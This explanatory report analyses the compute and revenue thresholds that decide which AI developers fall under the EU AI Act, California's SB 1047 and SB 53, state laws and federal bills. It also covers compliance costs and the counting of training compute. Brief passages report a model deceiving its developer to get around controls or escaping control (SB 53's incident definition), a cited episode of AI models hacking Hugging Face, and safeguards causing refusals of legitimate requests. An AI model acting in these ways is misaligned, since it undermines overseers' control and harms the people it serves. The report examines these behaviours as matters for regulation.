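# Compute and revenue thresholds that decide which AI developers must meet safety mandates

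## Why safety laws draw a line between developers

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence put safety duties on only a few developers. Lawmakers pick them out with a coverage threshold, which can be an amount of computation used to train a model, an amount of money the developer earns or spends, or some mix of these. A developer above the threshold is a covered developer. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a California law of 2025 both contain coverage thresholds.

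Lawmakers want a coverage threshold to impose similar safety costs on all the leading developers, so that none gains by skimping, and to spare firms too small to matter or too poor to comply. Whether one threshold can do both depends on which developers fall just below it. A developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), find a method that needs less computation for the same ability, or train someone else's finished model a little further (fine-tuning). Each of these developers might compete with the covered firms while having few or no obligations under the law.

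### How developers build a model

A general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, called the architecture. Developers set the parameters through training, in which they repeatedly feed the model text or other data, measure the error in its predictions, called the loss, and adjust the parameters to reduce that error.

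Pre-training, the long first run, produces a model with broad abilities but unrefined behavior. The developer then adapts the model by fine-tuning it on smaller, selected datasets and by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts it further based on people's ratings of its answers. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Heim and Koessler (2024) put the computation for fine-tuning at usually around 1% of that for pre-training. But they also cited estimates that the improvements developers make after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Developers can therefore add a lot of ability with little extra computation, which is a problem for any law that counts computation.

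Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It differs from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations performed per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26, the figure in several American texts.

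Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss, and a lower loss tends to go with better results on the tasks people care about. Developers acted on this, and according to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to the end of 2023. But larger models did worse on some tasks, at least for a while, and some skills seem to appear in jumps. Scaling laws also summarise past results and are not guaranteed to keep holding.

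### The penalty for being careful alone

Meeting safety duties can take a developer's money and time and reduce its models' performance. Suppose two equally strong developers are each considering three months of extra testing before a release. If only one tests, it loses three months of customers to its rival, along with revenue that would have helped pay for its next model. If both test, they both lose time but neither falls behind. Both might prefer that outcome and still skip the testing, because neither can count on the other to do it.

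*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a federal approval scheme modelled on aircraft certification. It lists skimping on safety under intense competition among the features of the AI industry that raise the risk of large-scale harm. A related problem is that the risks fall on everybody while the rewards go to a few, so even a developer with no rivals would have reason to spend too little on safety.

A legal duty on both developers solves the problem in the example, because being careful no longer puts either one behind the other. But this works only among the developers the law binds. If the law exempts a third developer whose model is nearly as good, the two covered firms lose their three months to that developer instead.

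Lawmakers have had sensible reasons not to apply safety mandates to every AI developer. A catastrophic-risk assessment of a university group's small model would add almost no safety, and someone at the regulator would have to read it. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold saves effort for developers and regulators by screening out the much larger share of models that are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. The exemption is deliberate, but it needs checking to see whether it goes to harmless developers or to serious competitors.

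### Why lawmakers counted computation

A large part of the case for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins. They have to do so anyway, because large runs cost millions of dollars and tie up tens of thousands of chips. Duties can therefore start early, such as a requirement to protect the model's parameters against theft during training. Developers cannot test a model's abilities before it exists. The EU's legislators acknowledged a version of this in the AI Act's preamble, which states that the full range of a model's capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). The number of users, another possible measure, is known even later.

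A compute threshold is also hard to evade. With a given method, a developer who uses less compute to stay under it gets a weaker model, whereas a developer could lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without losing much real ability. Outsiders can check compute too, since a cloud company knows how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs.

Heim and Koessler treat gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning methods that reach the same ability with less compute, as natural progress rather than evasion. That seems a fair description of motives, but the motive makes no difference to a covered firm, because a rival that reaches the same ability with compute below the threshold is exempt either way.

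Compute also roughly tracks a developer's wealth. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they called rather optimistic, and left out staff and experiments. A compute threshold therefore also separates developers by budget, but its effect changes over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years on the chips used for machine learning, so each year smaller firms can afford to cross a fixed threshold. Better methods also let capable models fall below it. Unless lawmakers update the threshold, it will cover more firms they meant to exempt and miss more models they meant to regulate.

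### A filter or a verdict

A threshold can work as a filter, which decides who gets a closer look, or as a verdict, which decides whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. Even defenders of compute thresholds want them only as filters. Heim and Koessler's reason is that compute is linked to risk only through three imperfect correlations, between compute and loss, loss and capability, and capability and risk. The last is probably the weakest, because how much harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and failures.

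From this they conclude that a crude measure should trigger only requirements that are cheap to meet and that a regulator can withdraw, while costly and final requirements can rest on precise measures. They think a developer that crosses a compute threshold should notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. They would also allow some precautions at that stage, provided that the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. They compare this to the process at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds some level and only then carries out a full assessment.

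*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that compute should never determine whether a risky activity goes ahead, and compares it with measures that might. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk nearly that reliably, so the paper recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. These are abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon, that call for extra safeguards once a model has them.

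The distinction affects competition as well as safety. An exempt developer gains almost no advantage if its rivals above the line only have to send a notice. If those rivals must do months of work, the line imposes a large burden on them before anyone has examined their models, even though it is formally still a filter. *Certified Safe* proposes one of the more demanding schemes. Developers would need a regulator's permission before training any model planned to use more than some large amount of compute, and they would have to pass an agreed set of experiments before release. Compute would decide only who enters this burdensome process, but the paper lists among its main challenges that a compute threshold might fail to exempt safe models.

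### The first lines, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, drew the first prominent American line between AI developers. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). The order defined these models largely by what they could do, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's dangerous flaws).

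These thresholds were a stopgap until the Secretary set technical conditions. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The thresholds were a filter in Heim and Koessler's sense, and a light one. When *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, no existing model had crossed the reporting line. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). A federal order of June 2026 instead encourages developers of the most advanced systems to give the government access 30 days before release and forbids agencies to impose licensing, according to Defense One (2026).

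The EU set its line ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and attached more duties to it. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities. Its developer may contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). This is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe, since models that the threshold catches by mistake can be excluded.

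Both houses of California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 at the end of August 2024. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a "covered model" was one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model also counted if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, defended the spending tests on the ground that they would exempt most smaller startups.

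The dollar test would have had a larger effect than its supporters stressed. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that rate, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26, so a model just over the compute threshold would have cost too little to be covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the bill fixed the dollar amounts apart from adjustment for inflation. As chips grew cheaper, $100 million would have bought more compute, so the duties would have begun at a higher and higher level of compute.

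Developers above the line had heavy duties. Before training began, they needed protections against sophisticated intruders, the ability to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. Before release, they had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage. They could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable, and from 2026 they had to hire an outside auditor every year. The ban on release depended on risk rather than compute, but the duties before training depended only on size and spending.

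Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California needed safety protocols and that it might have to act without Congress. He objected to the bill's focus on the most expensive and largest models, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill did not consider where a system was used, so a large model would face strict standards even for the most basic functions.

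The point about specialised models is a good one, but it is a better reason to add rules than to drop the rule on large models. The federal order had already partly addressed it by setting a separate, much lower threshold for biological models, and SB 1047 had no such threshold. Newsom's wish to evaluate a system's "actual risks" regardless of cost and compute is harder to satisfy, because somebody must first decide which of many thousands of models to evaluate, and a threshold helps make that choice. His objection to the costs that SB 1047 imposed before any evaluation was stronger. His message did not address exempt competitors that sell the same customers a general-purpose model that is almost as good and cheaper to train.

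Wiener replied that the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. The next year's bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It kept a compute threshold but asked much less of developers and replaced the spending test with a revenue test. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the full duties fell on developers with both extraordinarily high compute and more than $500 million in annual revenue, while those that met only the compute test had to publish a high-level transparency report. Because the new test measured a company's revenue rather than its spending on a training run, a company with rich backers and few customers could spend $100 million on a single model and still have to publish only the transparency report.

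## The laws, their lines and what they require

As of 4 December 2026, four enacted laws had a coverage threshold, including California's SB 53. Several bills then before Congress would also single out powerful models or their developers.

| Regime | Who is covered | Main duties | Sanction | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models over 10^25 FLOP | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
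| California SB 53 | Lower tier: over 10^26 operations. Upper tier: also over $500 million in annual revenue | Lower: transparency report, incident notices. Upper: also a published safety framework and quarterly risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same two lines | Close to California's, with faster incident notices and ownership filings | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
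| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines | Close to New York's, plus annual outside audits of the upper tier | Up to $3 million for a repeat violation | Enacted mid-2026; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Over 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | Reports and incident notices; then frameworks and audits; then licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Pending in the House |
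| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm" | Obey shutdown orders from the Department of Homeland Security | Shutdown | Proposed |
| American AI Security Act | "Covered" foundation models | Give the National Security Agency access before release | Release generally waits until the developer acts on the agency's recommendations | Pending in the House |

The three state laws use the same compute and revenue thresholds and share most of their definitions. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center says they appear to be a deliberate set, in which California supplies the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits.

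Utah's HB 286 used the same compute and revenue thresholds before it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House had written to the Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as signs of an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

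### Crossing the European line

None of the American state laws covers a company that trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, the same model counts as a systemic-risk model, and Article 52 of the AI Act requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks.

EU law generally requires developers of general-purpose models, whatever their size, to produce some documentation, including a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The developer must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one detailed way to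 meet these duties.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to fine general-purpose developers on 2 August 2026. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the 3% ceiling on fines is €600 million.

Most of the European duties concern the safety work itself. California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe their safety work, and largely lets them decide how much testing and security to do. A developer with low standards can therefore comply with SB 53 much more cheaply than with the European law.

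### From uncovered to covered in the United States

If the company then starts a larger run that it expects to pass 10^26 operations, it becomes a frontier developer under California law as soon as training begins, because the definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" such a model. But few of its duties apply before the model is released.

When it releases the model, it must publish a transparency report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which analysed the bill in September 2025, listed what a lower-tier developer has to include:

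- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- the intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Nothing on that list concerns danger. A system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains the same information, so a company that already publishes one has almost nothing more to write.

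The company also has to report critical safety incidents, which SB 53 defines in terms of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

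An incident is reportable if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. It is also reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of the model's parameters or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Late amendments narrowed the definition to this, leaving a strange gap. Any harm from a stolen model may come months after the theft, and the state would presumably want to know before then.

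In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft. A developer operating in all three states effectively has to meet the 72-hour limit.

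SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

### From the lower tier to the upper

The company becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must then also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework explains how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a risk, and how the findings affect decisions to release the model or use it extensively inside the company. It also covers outside assessors, protection of unreleased model parameters, incident response and internal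 governance.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages catastrophic risk, and then to keep its word, but sets no standard that the framework has to reach. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is hard to break. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a reasonable defence of the law's design, but the design allows two large developers to comply while spending very different amounts on safety.

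The company's transparency reports must now also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models. It must also give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously, and send whoever raised them monthly updates on the investigation.

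New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to keep up-to-date filings on their ownership and business. In an alert on the three state laws, the accounting firm KPMG lists a further charge for a large frontier developer's pro rata share of the state's costs in administering the act.

Only Illinois requires annual audits by an independent third party, starting in 2028. California's SB 53 once included independent audits from 2030, a revenue threshold of $100 million and a maximum penalty of $10 million. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators removed the audits, which were probably the bill's most expensive requirement for developers, raised the threshold to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty to $1 million.

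### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The main federal bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. They split up the draft and introduced its safety provisions on 23 July as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill uses the 10^26 line but replaces the states' two tiers with three, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

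Any frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, as under the state laws. Incident reports would be due within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe that an incident had occurred. The theft of model parameters would count as an incident even if nobody was harmed, which would close the gap in California's definition.

A large frontier developer would be one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliates. As under California's law, it would have to publish a framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the contents. An independent auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. Neither firm could have a financial stake in the other, and the auditor's fee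 could not depend on the result. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. It would also register with the Under Secretary, pay a fee and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more of it.

The thresholds for the top tier are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. These very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, an outside assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The annual auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, but the verifier would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The verifier would have access to unredacted material and report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

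Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard will be very hard to apply because a verifier would need a reliable estimate of the model's risk, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung doubted that anyone could yet produce one.

The June draft would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents and required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed verifier. The bill shortens that deadline and requires verifiers only for developers in the new top tier.

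According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could also order a frontier developer in any tier to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and a final order could be renewed only with a new finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

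For most other breaches, the maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the same formula in the June draft might be more lenient than the state laws, because those laws do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But the federal formula seems stricter for the most likely kind of breach. A developer that left its framework unpublished for 100 days could owe $100 million under the federal formula. If a court treated the same lapse as one violation of SB 53, the maximum would be $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million line.

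None of this was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both houses in the midterm elections. Politico reported that Trahan had begun reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again.

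As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. These areas make up most of what the three state laws cover. Trahan's outline of 19 November would leave more protective state laws in force. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

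### Bills that could hold back a release

Other proposals in Congress would give officials power over individual models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, before releasing a covered model or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and release plans.

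The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check the model for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after acting on the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release it without them. Under the executive order of June 2026, such access is voluntary.

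It is unclear which developers the bill would cover. It would have the Commerce Department write the regulations for "covered foundation models", and MeriTalk's account gives no compute, revenue or capability threshold for them. The uncertainty matters more here than it would in a disclosure law, because a covered developer could lose up to two months.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the bill's bipartisan sponsors cited an episode in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bill covers systems based on what they could do, so it does not depend on predicting danger from size in the way that compute and revenue thresholds do. But officials would need to know about a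 system before they could order it shut down, and the developers most likely to report to them are those already covered by other laws.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The draft would also override state AI laws.

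### What compliance costs

Most of the large published estimates of what AI regulation costs concern other rules. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, wrote that it could cost billions of dollars across the economy. He drew on amendments to California's consumer privacy law and on the regulations that followed President Biden's executive order. The privacy rules apply to many ordinary businesses, so a total that includes them is a poor guide to a frontier developer's costs.

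Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, published a much bigger number in November 2025. He estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The analysis counted state AI legislation of every kind, including 131 laws enacted in 2025. Because it estimates how overriding state laws would affect the federal budget, it cannot be used to calculate what SB 53 costs one company.

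The European Commission estimated compliance costs when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The estimate left out the systemic-risk duties because legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models later, during the negotiations.

The cost of the frontier laws themselves is hard to estimate well at this point. The first Illinois audits aren't due until 2028, New York's law has yet to take effect, and nobody has written the minimum requirements that the FRONTIER Act would impose. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but its cost is the difference between what developers spend now and what they would have spent without it, and several of its duties resemble things that leading developers already did voluntarily. Anthropic, one of those developers, supported the bill, which is some evidence that it expected modest compliance costs, though a company might also back a costly law that binds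 its rivals.

California's paperwork rules require an upper-tier developer to review one framework and send about four risk summaries a year, and to write a report for each new or substantially modified model. For a very large developer, the FRONTIER Act would add an annual registration, an annual compliance audit and at least two verifier reports.

Suppose the work California requires takes ten full-time staff at $400,000 each, though both numbers are guesses. That would come to $4 million a year, which is 0.8% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.02% for one with $20 billion. The real figures could easily be several times higher or lower. But most paperwork costs about the same whatever the size of the company, so the smallest firms in the tier spend the largest share of their revenue on it.

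Audit costs are harder to estimate. Auditing compliance with a written framework resembles work that accounting firms already do in other fields, but judging whether a developer's safeguards against catastrophe are adequate requires scarce technical experts, and the developer's own engineers would have to spend time answering their questions.

Several state laws probably add less burden than the industry suggests, at least for frontier developers. In remarks to the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads Wagener's association, said that inconsistent state rules are especially hard on smaller businesses. But the frontier laws exempt nearly all small businesses, and most of the definitions are the same from law to law. A covered developer can largely comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each rule, though it still has to file with three sets of officials.

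The larger costs are likely to come from evaluations, security and delay. A serious test of whether a model can help with biological weapons needs specialists, and the tests have to be redone as models improve. The cost of security could vary enormously, depending on whether the developer is trying to keep out ordinary criminals or a foreign intelligence service. Safeguards can also make a model refuse legitimate requests, which drives customers away. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to testing and security but lets them choose how much of each to do. The EU requires them to do the testing and security work, and the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements and verifiers could have the same effect in the United States. A reliable cost estimate would be most useful for these provisions, which are also the hardest to price in advance.

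The cost of delay rises with a company's revenue. If a new model would raise revenue by a tenth, a 30-day wait would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue about $4 million in sales, roughly the same as the hypothetical paperwork cost. A company with $20 billion would lose about $164 million. Both figures would double if the NSA used its full 60 days under the American AI Security Act, and they would be higher still if customers left for a competitor during the wait.

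## How training compute is counted

Developers initially count their own training compute, because outsiders rarely have the records needed to estimate it. The most detailed instructions are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. California's SB 53 names some kinds of training that count towards its threshold of 10^26 operations but gives no method for estimating the total.

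Both thresholds apply only to models built for general use. Under the guidelines, a model that can only transcribe speech, play chess or forecast the weather is not general-purpose, however much compute its training used. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. It allows exceptions for models that are narrower or broader than this test suggests. SB 53 covers only models that developers train on broad data and design for general use.

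### Estimating from the model

The guidelines let a developer choose its own method and describe two. One starts from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a standard model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

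C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and 38% of California's.

A token counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

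The formula works only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 60 billion of them on any one token, and trains on 15.6 trillion tokens. Putting all 600 billion into the formula gives 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's line. Training the model actually takes about a tenth of that, 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the line. The general rule behind the formula, which multiplies the operations in one full training pass by the number of passes, gives the lower figure.

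### Estimating from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips. The developer multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and the share of that peak they achieved on average (U):

C = N × L × H × U

The last term, utilisation, is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, run for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilisation, they perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The run passes the EU's threshold on the fourth day and California's on the thirty-fourth.

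Utilisation is the easiest term to get wrong. The Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which would raise the total for this run to 3.9 × 10^26 but make no legal difference. If the developer had 40,000 chips instead, the run would total 1.09 × 10^26 at 35% utilisation and 9.3 × 10^25 at 30%, so a five-point error would determine whether the company was a frontier developer in California.

A developer whose chips changed during the run can calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results. Every developer must count all operations equally, including those done at low numerical precision to save time.

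The hardware method suits messy projects because developers can use it without knowing what the model was doing at each moment. For the same reason, it can overstate the total. For instance, the guidelines let developers leave out operations that a chip repeats only to save memory, but a total based on chip-hours includes them unless someone subtracts them.

### What goes into the total

Under the AI Act's preamble, the "cumulative" amount of training compute covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that developers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Reinforcement learning counts because it changes the model's parameters. A developer that merges existing models or starts from existing parameters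 must also add the compute used to produce them.

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. When the data is not publicly accessible, a developer must count the compute spent generating it, including the compute for samples it discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

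Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the generating model is the same size as the model being trained, generating the 100 samples takes more than three times as much compute as training on the 10 that are kept.

The guidelines leave out several other uses of compute:

- tests that only measure the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming
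- experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something
- synthetic data that anyone can access
- auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, which a later section takes up

Under the item on experiments, compute from a failed run appears not to count if the developer abandons the run and starts again from scratch. The engineers learned something from the run, but its compute did not contribute to the final model. The compute does count if the developer starts the next run from the abandoned parameters. A company that needs five attempts to train a model can therefore have the same official total as one that succeeds the first time, even though it used far more compute.

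SB 53's shorter rule counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It does not mention synthetic data, failed runs or evaluations. The statute lists what the total "shall include" but does not say that the list is complete, so a regulator could argue that generating training data is part of training, and a developer could argue that it is not.

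Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 for generating private synthetic data. Under the EU's rule the total is 1.05 × 10^26. On the narrow reading of SB 53, which excludes the synthetic data, it is 9.5 × 10^25, which would leave the developer outside the Californian law. This difference will matter more as developers move compute from pre-training to later stages, where training a model is harder to separate from preparing its data.

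### Estimating before training

Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will, and they usually learn before they meet it. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25.

The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer reached it. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement, and the developer must record its assumptions. If a developer reports 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the actual figure could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 × 10^25 to 2.6 × 10^25.

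The margin of error matters most for models just below the threshold. A model with an honest estimate of 8 × 10^24 might really have taken 1.04 × 10^25. The guidelines therefore require developers below the threshold to keep tracking their actual and expected compute, during training and for as long as the model is in use. They treat everything the developer does to a model after its main pre-training run as work on the same model, so a model that starts below the threshold can cross it months later after enough reinforcement learning. The two-week period begins when it crosses.

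A developer that fails to give the required notice can be fined, and the Commission can still classify its model as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 requires no equivalent notice, so a company that passes 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer without having to tell the state.

### Contesting the classification

A developer can contest its model's systemic-risk classification when it notifies the European Commission, mainly by arguing that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. It also strongly advises developers to send details such as the number of parameters, the training data and the methods used. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

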